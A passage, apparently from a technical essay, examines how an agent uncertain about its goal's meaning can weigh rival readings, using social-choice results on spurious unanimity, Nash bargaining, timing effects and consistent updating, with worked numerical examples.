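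The robot sees that the cake is red. A red cake has probability 0.9 under the North model and 0.1 under the South model, so the probability of North rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Whether the probability that the guest is Alice also rises depends on the *joint prior*, the probabilities the robot assigned beforehand to each pairing of a bakery with a guest.

If the choice of bakery doesn't depend on the guest, each of the four pairings starts at 0.25. After the red cake, the pairings with Alice add up to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25. The pairings with Bob add up to the same amount, so Alice's probability stays at 0.5, and the robot has learned about the bakeries but not about its instruction.

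Now suppose people buying for Alice usually go to North and people buying for Bob usually go to South. North with Alice and South with Bob start with a probability of 0.4 each, and the other two pairings start at 0.1 each. After the red cake, Alice's pairings add up to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37 and Bob's to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.13. Alice's probability is therefore 0.37/0.50 = 0.74. If North bakes only for Alice and South only for Bob, Alice's probability is 0.9.

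| Bakery and guest | Prior of each matching pair | Prior of each mismatched pair | Probability of Alice after red | Best action after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Half each |
| Partly tied | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.74 | Whole cake to Alice |
| Fully tied | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | Whole cake to Alice |

Weight shifting, as the theorem describes it, gives the last row. An agent that treats the choice of reading as a question of fact should pick the action α that maximises

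Σ P(m, r | h) · Eₘ[Uᵣ | h, α]

where the sum covers every pairing of a model m with a reading r, and h is the history so far. The theorem's formula includes only the pairings of each reading with its own model, which amounts to giving all the others a probability of zero. The shift is therefore justified as learning only so far as the model and the reading stand or fall together.

Treating a partial tie as a full one does more harm as evidence accumulates. Suppose the same bakery sends ten cakes for the same guest, and all of them are red. Weight shifting would favour Alice's reading by 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) to one. But if bakery and guest are only partly tied, the probability that the guest is Alice can never exceed 0.8, because that is its value when the bakery is certainly North. It reaches 0.79 after two red cakes and barely changes after that. Bob's reading should therefore keep a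 probability of about one fifth, but weight shifting would reduce it to almost zero.

In some cases, good prediction is evidence about what the goal means because of how the example is set up. In the slippery corridor, the translated goal applies only if there are five cells, and the original goal applies only if there are four. Evidence about the corridor is therefore also evidence about which version of the goal is relevant, and an increase in weight from 0.5 to 0.67 is ordinary learning.

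Good prediction and correct interpretation can also be more weakly connected. For example, if one engineer supplied both a model and an interpretation of the goal, good forecasts may indicate that the engineer was careful in general. But someone who understands floors very well can still misunderstand an instruction, so the connection is only partial and has a ceiling like the one in the bakery example.

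### Nobody to bet with

If good prediction isn't tied to what the goal means, only the betting interpretation is left, and it is hard to apply to a single agent. In Critch's cake example, the two utilities add up to 30 after the bet and 40 after sharing, whether the cake turns out red or green.

Comparing totals assumes that Alice's and Bob's utilities are on a common scale, but the objection doesn't depend on that. Suppose they both assign probability p to the cake being red. The bet is then worth 30p to Alice, which beats sharing only if p is above 2/3, and 30(1 − p) to Bob, which beats sharing only if p is below 1/3. No single belief makes the bet better for both of them, so they accept it only because they disagree about the colour.

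An agent may have several models, but once it has given each a probability, it has one overall probability for red and nobody to bet with. If the robot thinks Alice and Bob equally likely to be the guest, and the colour is unrelated to which of them it is, giving the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green is worth

0.5 × 30p + 0.5 × 30(1 − p) = 15

whatever p is. Sharing is worth 20.

The same policy becomes worthwhile when the colour indicates who the guest is. It is worth 30 when it picks the right person, so it beats sharing if it picks correctly more than two thirds of the time. In the partly tied case it is right 74% of the time and worth 22.2 on average, and in the fully tied case it is worth 27. It breaks even with sharing when each bakery's cakes go to its usual guest about 71% of the time. If the tie is weaker, the colour is still evidence about the instruction, but not enough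 to justify risking the whole cake.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Economists have debated agreements like the cake bet for decades. Mongin (2015) named the problem in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. *Spurious unanimity* is agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs, so the parties' reasons can't all be right. The Pareto principle is the assumption in Harsanyi's theorem that the observer follows the individuals wherever they are unanimous.

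Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to bring in a great many foreign goods and people, and hopes they will end a way of life it considers backward. The other group expects only a little extra traffic, and welcomes the convenience because it thinks the bridge will leave a valuable way of life intact. Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for it.

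His argument has three premises: an observer who ranks options for society needs reasons for the ranking, the bare fact that people prefer an option is not a reason, and the observer may use only the people's own preferences and the reasons behind them. So when those reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for endorsing the shared preference. The agreement then doesn't settle the question, though this doesn't mean the observer should oppose the bridge.

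The third premise reflects a respect for individuals that an agent doesn't owe to readings of its goal. The agent can investigate for itself whether the bridge would bring a flood or a trickle, and then use the answer to evaluate every reading.

Mongin also showed how easily such agreements arise. He used Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which a rational person acts on personal probabilities and utilities. If two people's probabilities differ at all, there is some event that one thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Suppose they also rank two outcomes in opposite ways. Both will then prefer an option that gives the first person's favourite outcome if the event happens, and the second person's if it doesn't, to an option with the outcomes swapped.

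Even a tiny difference in probabilities is enough. If Alice gives red a probability of 60% and Bob gives it 59%, they can bet that the cake is red and that a random event with an 84% chance also happens. Alice gives this combination a probability of 50.4% and Bob gives it 49.6%. So any two readings with slightly different models can produce spurious agreements if the agent has enough policies to choose from.

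### Restricting the principle to shared probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, proposed a narrower principle, using the example of a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each agrees to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. They can't both be right, and society shouldn't conclude that the duel is a good idea just because both want it.

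Under their restricted condition, society has to follow a unanimous judgement only when everybody agrees on the probability of every outcome of the options concerned. They state the condition for indifference, so if everybody is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They proved that, if society acts on a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, the condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities. Making all the weights positive requires further conditions.

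Let aⱼ be the weight on utility function Uⱼ, and cₖ the weight on the probabilities of model k. Up to a constant, society's expected utility is then

Σₖ Σⱼ cₖ aⱼ Eₖ[Uⱼ]

Here every utility function is evaluated under every model. This is the same calculation the robot makes when bakery and guest are independent, because the weight on each pairing is the product of a weight for the model and a weight for the reading. Evidence changes the weights on the models but not the weights on the readings. In the cake example with equal weights, a red cake raises the probability of Alice's model to 0.9, but her utility still has the same weight as Bob's, so they share the cake.

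This theorem doesn't cover a tie between model and reading, because it assumes that the value of an outcome to society doesn't depend on unknown facts about the world. In the tied bakery example, the value does depend on such a fact, since giving the cake to Alice is worthwhile only if she is the guest. Mongin and Pivato consider dropping this assumption to satisfy the full Pareto principle, but they advise against it because an agent's preferences would no longer determine a unique set of probabilities. This seems a smaller loss for a machine that already has probabilities in its world model, since nobody has to infer them from its choices.

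Agreement about probabilities can mislead as well. Mongin describes an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball and put it back without telling each other its colour. An observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Only someone who drew a white ball will answer "odd", because the other person probably drew a black one. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and the right answer is "even".

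Mongin and Pivato use this idea to argue against the restricted condition. Two people start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for three states. One learns that the third state is false and now gives the first a probability of 96%. The other learns that the first is false and now gives the third 96%. They therefore agree that an option paying 100 in either the first or third state has a 96% chance of paying, and that an option paying 100 in the second state has a 4% chance. The restricted condition favours the first option, even though their combined information leaves only the second state.

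The remedy in the urn case is to share the information. Mongin notes that if the two people heard each other's answers, both would change their minds and their new agreement would be sound. The equivalent for an agent with several readings is to fit every model to all the evidence before comparing them. Otherwise, the urn problem could recur within one agent, for example if one model were trained on one sensor's records and another on a second sensor's.

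Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue more broadly that what a group should believe is an epistemic problem, while how much each person's utility should count is an ethical one, and they see no reason why one theorem should solve both. The first of their two principles uses events whose probabilities people nearly agree on even when their other beliefs differ, such as the value of a late decimal digit of some quantity. It implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and it places no constraint on the group's beliefs. The second applies when people have the same preferences over two possible outcomes, and it keeps the group's beliefs within the range spanned by its members' beliefs. This separation suits an agent whose models are independent of its readings of the goal. If the two are tied, the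 question of which reading is correct is partly epistemic.

### Which disagreements do no harm

The restricted condition leaves out any agreement that involves different probabilities, including some that look sensible. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) proposed a less demanding test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. An option passes if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and there is also some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all still prefer it.

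In the 2013 version of the paper, Gilboa and colleagues contrast a bet on the price of oil with an investment. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She gives it a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry gives it only a 30% chance, but he will put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. By his estimate, he gains 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million on average. The deal passes because it would suit both of them if they both accepted Barry's estimate. The cake bet fails because no probability of red is both above 2/3 and below 1/3.

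Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the option under each party's beliefs in turn. Suppose the loser of the cake bet received a consolation prize worth 12. At even odds, each person's expected value would be 21, which is more than they would get by sharing, so this version passes the no-betting test. But by Alice's estimate, Bob's expected value would be only 13.8, so it fails the stricter test.

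A numerical example that Mongin and Pivato use to illustrate spurious unanimity passes both tests. Person A gives the first of two states a probability of 0.6, and person B gives it 0.4. One option gives A 20 and B −10 in the first state, and the reverse in the second. Each expects 8 from this option, compared with 0 from the alternative, and each supports it because they expect to win. But each would still expect 5 at even odds, and 2 under the other person's beliefs.

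So contradictory reasons don't always lead to a bad choice. The total in this example is 10 in either state, so an agent that had one set of beliefs and counted the two utilities equally would also take the option. An agent with several readings can check whether the gain from a proposed policy depends on disagreement by recalculating it under a single belief.

The no-betting test can't choose a policy by itself, because it reduces the number of changes that count as improvements and so leaves more policies that can't be improved on. It also assumes that each party has definite probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for parties who don't.

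### Whether parties are entitled to their own beliefs

Defenders of the full Pareto principle can reply that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues themselves accept that nobody can objectively measure the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next year. If Ann and Bill want to bet on it, it isn't obvious whose probability should overrule theirs. Critch has a practical reason to respect such bets. He wants to make sharing a machine more attractive than building rival ones, and owners would have less reason to share a machine that turned down bets they wanted.

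Mongin and Pivato set out the classic objection that a person's authority over their own values doesn't extend to matters of fact. An observer has to accept that Alice likes cake, but can check her claim about the cake's colour.

Neither defence carries over well to readings, because one depends on people's right to their own opinions and the other on their ability to leave and build a rival machine.

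Another defence does apply here. Mongin and Pivato report an argument by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse that the line between outcomes and beliefs depends on how finely one describes the world. "Alice gets the cake" looks like an outcome, but it is also a gamble on whether the cake is fresh, and the 30 that Alice assigns to it may already include her opinion about that. An observer who tries to judge outcomes without using the parties' beliefs may have to start again each time the description becomes finer. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse construct a case in which such an observer switches between two options forever, while a ranking based on the parties' own expectations stays the same.

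Each time an agent's model of the world changes, something it had treated as a final outcome can become a gamble. The agent can evaluate all its readings of the goal under its most detailed current model, but a later model may reverse the result. That is a reason for caution about any current ranking, but it doesn't explain why a reading should be judged by a model the agent considers wrong.

### Vague beliefs don't remove the conflict

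So far each party has had exact probabilities. Recent results show that allowing each party a range of probabilities eases the conflict less than one might expect, given that ranges can overlap.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies parties who consider many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. Each distribution p has a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible ones. A party ranks option f at least as high as option g only if

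Eₚ[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ Eₚ[u(g)]

for every p. The less plausible a distribution is, the larger its penalty and the less it can affect the ranking. Nakamura assumes that society's preferences have the same form and that, for each party, there is a pair of outcomes that only that party cares about. If society follows every unanimous preference, it must give some party a weight of zero unless there is at least one distribution that all the parties find most plausible.

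Danan and colleagues had earlier considered parties who treat every distribution in their range as equally plausible, and found that any overlap between the ranges was enough to avoid ignoring either party. Overlap is no longer enough when the parties find some distributions more plausible than others. If Alice's single best estimate for red is 60% and Bob's is 59%, one of them must be ignored, no matter how willing each is to consider the other's figure.

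This is consistent with Critch's theorem, because a weight-shifting policy respects both parties by making the importance of each utility function depend on what the agent observes, which Nakamura's form of social preference doesn't allow. But the result does mean that making an agent's beliefs less precise isn't enough to let it keep fixed weights, judge each reading by those beliefs and respect every agreement between the readings.

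Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that spurious unanimity can occur even when everybody has the same range of beliefs. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in the other, and Bob the reverse. Both think the probability of Ann's good state could be from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would expect 10 from the reform if the probability were 0.8, and Bob would expect 10 if it were 0.2.

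Kurata and Nakamura consider a principle that would require society to withhold that judgement whenever everybody does. But the reform's total is −40 in either state, so the status quo is better under any belief if the two count equally. They prove that a society following the principle can generally count only one person's utility, even if everybody has the same range of beliefs. It can count more than one person's utility only if those people all assign the same exact probability to each state. If society applies the principle only where people's tastes agree, it can count everybody's utility.

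An agent with rival readings therefore has to compare them under the same model each time. Giving every reading the same set of models isn't enough, because the agent could evaluate one reading under the model most favourable to it and another under a different model, and so find agreement that none of its models supports. The agent can give a reading extra weight for a model's success only to the extent that the reading is tied to that model.

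## Why a bargained compromise stops being the bargain once evidence arrives

When all of an agent's readings share one model, they predict equally well, so evidence does not shift their weights. Evidence can still change which compromise Nash bargaining selects, because it changes how much the agent can gain under each reading. A bargain struck before the evidence arrives will therefore usually differ from one struck afterwards, and an agent that waits to bargain can do worse under every reading.

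### Two readings and a coin

Suppose an agent has to tidy a library. Under reading A, the shelves should look neat, and under reading B, people should be able to find books easily. A fair coin decides where the agent will work. If it lands heads, the agent works in the display hall, where it can gain up to 10 under A or up to 1 under B. If it lands tails, the agent works in the archive, where the limits are 1 for A and 10 for B. In either place the agent can divide its time between the two readings, so the gains trade off linearly. After heads, for example, each unit gained under B means giving up 10 units under A. Without a bargain the agent does nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Both readings use the same model, in which the coin is fair.

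If the agent bargains after heads and spends a fraction t of its time on A, the Nash product is 10t × (1 − t). This is largest when t is one half, which gives A 5 and B 0.5. After tails the numbers are reversed. If the agent bargains before the flip, it can choose a policy for both outcomes, and the Nash solution is to spend all its time on A after heads and on B after tails.

| When the agent bargains | Gains (A, B) after heads | Gains (A, B) after tails | Expected gains (A, B) |
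|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
| After the flip | (5, 0.5) | (0.5, 5) | (2.75, 2.75) |

Waiting for the coin to land lowers each reading's expected payoff by 2.25, or almost half. The early bargain does better because it includes a trade in which B loses 0.5 after heads so that A can gain 5, and A does the same for B after tails. Once the coin has landed, only one half of this trade is left, so one reading would lose 0.5 and get nothing in return.

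Each of the later bargains is Pareto-optimal when the agent makes it. After heads, anything better for A than (5, 0.5) is worse for B, and (0.5, 5) is Pareto-optimal after tails for the same reason. The agent can improve on the pair only before the flip, when it can accept a loss after one outcome in exchange for a gain after the other. Whether a bargain is Pareto-optimal therefore depends on what the agent knows when judging it.

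### How the implied weights move

A Nash solution implicitly weights each party by one divided by that party's gain. Before the coin flip, each party's expected gain is 5, so the weights are equal. Heads favours A, but the new bargain then gives A a tenth of B's weight (1/5 against 1/0.5). After tails, B gets a tenth of A's weight.

If beliefs are shared, an agent that keeps the 1:1 weights will carry out the original plan, because after heads A's 10 counts for more than B's 1. At 1:10 the two count equally, so the weighted sum is the same however the agent divides its time, and the Nash product then selects the midpoint.

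Bellman's principle doesn't prevent this reversal because the Nash product isn't a sum over outcomes. Write a_H and b_H for the gains after heads, and a_T and b_T for the gains after tails. The product of the expected gains is

¼(a_H + a_T)(b_H + b_T) = ¼(a_H·b_H + a_T·b_T + a_H·b_T + a_T·b_H)

An agent that waits maximises a_H·b_H after heads or a_T·b_T after tails. It ignores a_H·b_T and a_T·b_H, the terms that multiply what one reading gets after heads by what the other gets after tails. Under the early plan, the whole product of 25 comes from a_H·b_T, which is 10 × 10.

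Evidence may also arrive gradually. Suppose the agent gets a hint about the coin and now gives heads a probability of q. The original plan is then worth 10q to A and 10(1 − q) to B, so its implied weights on A and B are (1 − q) to q. A new Nash bargain gives the same plan until q passes 10/11 (about 0.91), then starts to shift the agent's time in the display hall from A to B.

| Probability of heads | Implied weights, A to B | Gains (A, B) the new bargain plans for heads |
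|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1:1 | (10, 0) |
| 0.75 | 1:3 | (10, 0) |
| 0.9 | 1:9 | (10, 0) |
| 0.95 | 1:10 | (7.6, 0.24) |
| 1 | 1:10 | (5, 0.5) |

So an agent that bargains again after each piece of evidence may keep the same policy for a long time, even as the weights behind it shift against the reading whose prospects are improving. The shift has nothing to do with accuracy, because both readings made the same forecast. The starting point also matters. If the agent had first bargained when q was 0.75, it would have begun with weights of 1:3, which could lead to different choices later.

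Nash's rule doesn't depend on units, so the early plan doesn't require a common scale for the two readings. It uses a comparison within each reading. A has ten times as much to gain in the display hall as in the archive, and B has the reverse. Every utility function contains this information, but a bargain struck after the flip leaves it out because Nash's rule then applies only to the one remaining situation.

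### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, the best-known alternative to Nash's rule, also reverses. It gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible. After heads, A could gain at most 10 and B at most 1. The largest fraction the agent can give both is half, which gives (5, 0.5). After tails, it gives them (0.5, 5). Before the flip, each reading could expect at most 5.5, by getting all of the agent's time in both places. The largest fraction the agent can give both is then 10/11, which gives (5, 5).

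The two rules agree here because the example is simple. After heads, dividing A's utilities by 10 makes the situation symmetric. Any rule that always picks a single outcome, doesn't depend on units, treats the parties alike and leaves no possible gain unused must therefore split the gains equally in the rescaled units. The same holds after tails, so every such rule gives the readings 2.75 each if the agent waits.

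Baris (2012), in *Essays on Uncertainty in Public Economics and Cooperative Bargaining*, has an example in which the rules give different divisions. Two travellers in the Sahara find 10 gallons of water. One has a nine-gallon container and the other a three-gallon one. If each gallon is worth 1 to whoever carries it away, the Nash solution is 7 and 3, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is 7.5 and 2.5, which fills both containers to five sixths.

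If a coin toss decides beforehand who gets which container, each traveller expects 5 gallons under either rule, the same as under the best early plan. Waiting doesn't reduce what either traveller expects because, whichever way the coin lands, a gallon given up by one is a gallon gained by the other.

In Baris's second version, the smaller set is a sound one-gallon bottle and a leaky two-gallon container that wastes a gallon for every gallon it holds. The best early plan gives 9 gallons to whoever has the large container and 1 to the other, so each traveller still expects 5. If they wait, the Nash solution gives them 5.5 and 2.75 gallons, an average of 4.125, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 6.6 and 2.2, an average of 4.4. Under both rules, some water goes into the leaky container to compensate the unlucky traveller, which both travellers would have agreed in advance not to do.

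### Myerson's two theorems on timing

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules are free of this problem. Each situation is a set of utility combinations the parties can attain, and a rule picks one point from each set. The sets must be convex and comprehensive. A set is comprehensive if, whenever the parties can reach some combination, they can also reach any combination in which some get less and none get more.

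Let S and T be two situations, and let λ be the probability of S. If the parties plan ahead, they choose from the set of averages λS + (1 − λ)T. If they wait, they choose from S or from T. A rule f is *linear* if the timing makes no difference:

f(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T)

Myerson's first theorem is that a linear, Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian. Such a rule always picks a point with the highest weighted sum of utilities, using the same nonnegative weights in every situation.

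A rule that is linear and Pareto-optimal must maximize the same weighted sum in every situation. Suppose instead that some changes to its choices, averaged over the situations with suitable probabilities, would benefit everyone. Because the rule is linear, its early choice is the average of its later choices, so the parties could improve on it by planning those changes in advance. That would contradict Pareto-optimality, so no average of changes can benefit everyone. As in the geometric argument for Harsanyi's weights, a straight line then separates the averages from the region where everyone gains, and its slope gives a single set of weights under which no change in any situation raises the weighted sum.

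In the library example, moving from (5, 0.5) to (10, 0) after heads raises A's gain by 5 and lowers B's by 0.5. The matching move after tails lowers A's gain by 0.5 and raises B's by 5. On average, the two moves raise each reading's gain by 2.25. Refusing the first move makes sense only if B's weight is at least ten times A's, and refusing the second only if A's is at least ten times B's, so no fixed weights can justify both refusals.

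Conversely, if a rule maximises the same weighted sum in every situation, with all weights positive, nobody can improve on it in advance without making some party worse off. This also holds for an agent that makes many decisions in a row, provided the gains from each add up. It can fail when decisions interact. For example, if the first decision allots a printer and the second allots the ink, the value of the ink depends on who got the printer.

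When a weighted sum produces a tie, the way the rule breaks it must not depend on timing either. For two parties, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed that the linear rules satisfying a weak form of Pareto-optimality are exactly the utilitarian ones with egalitarian tie-breaking.

Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one does not specify the weights. An agent could choose them by bargaining, but it would have to bargain only once and keep those weights, because a second bargain would generally produce different ones.

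The agent also can't keep the feature that made Nash's rule attractive, its independence from units. In the library, any rule that has this feature and treats the readings alike must split each situation in half, and the average of the two splits isn't Pareto-optimal. Baris attributes the general conflict between linearity and independence from units to Pechersky and to Myerson's *Linearity, Concavity, and Scale Invariance in Social Choice Functions* (1978).

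Baris avoids the conflict by requiring linearity only across situations in which each party's largest possible gain is the same. This leads to the normalised utilitarian solution, which divides each party's gain by its largest possible gain and maximises the total. The restriction excludes many cases, including the leaky-container case, where a traveller's largest possible gain is 9 or 3 depending on the coin. After the flip, the rule gives the travellers 5 and 3 gallons, an average of 4, which is less than under either Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky.

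### Agreeing to plan early

Myerson's second theorem starts from a weaker condition. A rule is *concave* if planning ahead gives every party at least as much as waiting does:

f(λS + (1 − λ)T) ≥ λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T)

Under a concave rule, timing can affect the outcome, but the parties won't disagree about when to choose, because all of them are content to choose early. It is a theorem that a concave rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian if it is also Pareto-optimal and unaffected by the removal of options it wouldn't have picked. An egalitarian rule gives the parties equal gains on a fixed scale.

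Under the egalitarian rule, waiting greatly lowers each reading's expected value in the library example. After heads, the only equal division that wastes nothing gives each reading 10/11, or about 0.91. The same is true after tails, so each reading's expected value is about 0.91 if the agent waits and 5 if it plans ahead. Planning ahead is better on both readings, so they don't conflict over timing.

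Nash's rule meets the theorem's other two conditions and belongs to neither family, so it can't be concave, and one party must sometimes do better by waiting to bargain until the evidence arrives. Suppose the evidence is a coin flip. Heads gives the agent 10 units to divide one for one between A and B, while tails gives A 6 and B 2 with no decision to make. The Nash solution after heads is (5, 5), so waiting gives A an expected 5.5 and B an expected 3.5. Before the flip, the agent has an expected total of 9 to divide, and the Nash solution is (4.5, 4.5). To reach it, the agent must plan to give A only 3 and B 7 after heads, to compensate B for getting less after tails.

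Here waiting loses nothing, because the total is 9 either way, but the two bargains differ, and each is better under a different reading. An agent that could choose when to bargain would therefore favour one reading by its choice of date.

An agent can be dynamically consistent without being indifferent to timing. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, distinguishes these properties with an example about disaster relief. Two people face a 5% chance of disaster. If it happens, they have 1,000 and 400, or 500 each if society makes a transfer. If it doesn't, they can have 500 and 1,000.

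A rule that favours whoever is worse off, applied to expected utilities, recommends against planning a transfer, because the worse-off person expects 525 without one and 500 with one. After the disaster, it recommends the transfer, because the worse-off person gets 500 with it and 400 without it. Adding up the utilities leads to the same choice both times, because 1,400 is more than 1,000.

Society could instead take the welfare of whoever is worse off in each possible outcome and average those figures. The plan with the transfer scores 500 and the plan without it scores 495, so society plans the transfer and still wants it when the disaster comes.

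The equivalent in the library would be to rank policies by the average of the Nash products after heads and after tails. This average is a sum over outcomes, so Bellman's principle applies and the agent never changes its plan. But it stays consistent by choosing the worse plan from the start. It splits its time equally wherever it works, which gives each reading 2.75 when another plan would give each 5.

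### Contracts that copy the later bargain

Signing a contract early, rather than bargaining late, helps only if the contract contains the right terms. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, considered a contract that promises the parties, in each possible outcome, what the Nash solution for that outcome would give them. They found that when the frontiers are smooth, such contracts are almost always inefficient at the time of signing.

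In their example, a laptop maker and a chip supplier share a profit that depends on what hardware each has ready when production starts. If the laptop uses old components, the profit is $12 million with either chip. If it uses new components, the profit is $15 million with a new chip and $9 million with an old one. Each firm knows whether its own hardware is old or new and thinks the other's is equally likely to be either. The laptop maker's utility is the money it receives, while the supplier dislikes risk and has a utility equal to the square root of the money it receives. When the profit is known, the Nash solution gives the supplier one third of it.

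A supplier with an old chip would therefore get $4 million or $3 million, depending on the laptop maker's components, and one with a new chip would get $4 million or $5 million. The laptop maker could instead offer a flat $3.5 million for an old chip and $4.5 million for a new one. Its expected income would stay at $8 million whichever components it had, and the supplier would no longer bear the risk. The improvement is small (the expected utility of a supplier with an old chip rises from 1.866 to 1.871), but it leaves neither company worse off.

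If a contract of this kind is efficient and each side has at least two possible types, rescaling one party's utility in a single outcome makes the contract inefficient. The rescaling doesn't affect the Nash solution within that outcome, but a plan made in advance must account for it, because it changes how much that outcome matters to the party relative to other outcomes.

The parties in this result have private information, unlike readings held by one agent. But if the firms could improve on a contract when each knows its own hardware, they could also have improved on it before either knew. An agent with several readings is in that earlier position. It gains nothing by writing down in advance the bargains it would have struck later.

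### Bargaining between experts who disagree

The readings in the library agree on the facts but disagree about what is valuable. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) studies the opposite case, in which experts want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. The experts see data and then use the Nash bargaining solution to choose a treatment. The paper compares this with a bargain made before the data arrive, which specifies a treatment for every possible result.

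In one of their examples, the choice is between two new medical procedures and the existing one, which is worth 0. Each new procedure helps in one state of the world and does greater harm in the other. For illustration, let the benefit be 1 and the harm 2. Expert 1 is 80% sure that the first procedure is right, and expert 2 is 80% sure that the second is. A trial will point to the right procedure with probability 0.75.

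If the experts bargain before the trial, they agree to use whichever procedure it favours. This agreement has an expected value of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 in either state. If they wait for the result and it favours the first procedure, expert 2 still gives that procedure only a 43% chance of being right and expects it to do more harm than good. Expert 2 refuses, and the experts keep the existing procedure. If the result favours the second procedure, expert 1 refuses for the same reason, so the trial never changes anything. The stronger the initial disagreement, the more evidence it takes to move them, and if both are certain, no amount of evidence is enough.

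The implied weights explain the difference. The early bargain amounts to giving the experts equal weights, as Nash's rule does here, and then shifting those weights according to how well each expert predicted the evidence. Expert 1 gave a result in favour of the first procedure a probability of 0.65, and expert 2 gave it 0.35, so these become their weights once that result arrives. Averaging their updated beliefs with these weights gives the first procedure a 75% chance of being right, which is enough to go ahead.

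In a bargain struck after the trial, the weights depend only on how much each expert now expects to gain, not on the likelihoods. The expert with the least to gain from a treatment therefore has the most influence over whether the group adopts it.

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo proved that this inertia occurs whenever there are two states, the data are informative, the experts' beliefs differ and the attainable payoffs have a smoothly curved frontier. Under the same conditions, some other plan does at least as well as the late bargains in both states and better in at least one. They also showed that, with two experts and any number of states, late bargaining is inefficient if the experts' forecasts of the data differ enough and the frontier is well behaved. The loss can disappear if the data are conclusive enough to bring everyone into agreement.

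The experts' early agreement depends on a disagreement about facts, as the bet over the cake did, but it isn't spurious unanimity. Following the trial is worth 0.25 whichever procedure is right, so a person would prefer it to keeping the existing procedure whatever they believed about which is right. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo similarly argue that speculation before the data arrive can be a way of using the evidence well when a group has to make one decision for everybody.

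A single agent with one utility function and two models can average the models and update by Bayes' rule, which in this example leads to the same policy as the early bargain. If it instead struck a new bargain between the models after every observation, it would stick to its current policy and learn too slowly. When each reading has its own model, both problems can arise together, because a new bargain leaves out the likelihoods needed to shift the weights and also moves weight away from the reading whose potential gain is now larger.

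## Which rules for combining readings survive new evidence

Recomputing the Nash bargain after every piece of evidence can give a worse result on every reading than a plan made in advance. Maximizing a fixed-weight sum of the readings avoids this when the same beliefs are used for all of them, but it ignores balance between the readings. Several theorems show that this trade-off is general, and that most ways around it require the agent to keep some record of the past.

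### The mother and the coin

Hayashi's *Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (2011) retells a story from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat to give to her daughter Abigail or her son Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a fair coin than give it to either outright. Before the flip, Benjamin has her sign a statement that she prefers a coin flip to giving the treat to Abigail. He loses, then shows her the statement and asks her to flip again. She replies that he had his chance, and gives the treat to Abigail.

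A *forward-looking rule* ranks the remaining options without regard to the past or to what could have happened but didn't. It supports Benjamin, because the mother can still give the treat to Abigail or flip a coin, and she has said in writing that she prefers to flip. But if she flips once more when he loses and lets him keep the treat when he wins, his chance of getting it is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and Abigail's is 1/4. If she follows the rule after every flip, whoever wins, she keeps flipping and never gives the treat to either child.

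Nash's rule has the same difficulty. Suppose the library agent has one spare hour that it can't divide, worth 1 to whichever reading it serves. Spending the hour on reading A gives gains of (1, 0), with a product of 0. Flipping a coin gives each reading an expected gain of 1/2, with a product of 1/4, so the agent flips. If the coin lands in favour of A, the agent still has the same options, and if it applies the rule again, it will flip again.

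Children have a claim to equal treatment that readings of a goal don't have. An agent may still want balance between its readings, because a policy worth nothing under one of them is a disaster if that reading is correct. This preference for balance comes from caution about what the goal means, but it conflicts with a forward-looking rule in the same way as equal treatment of children does.

### Why a forward-looking rule leads to a weighted sum

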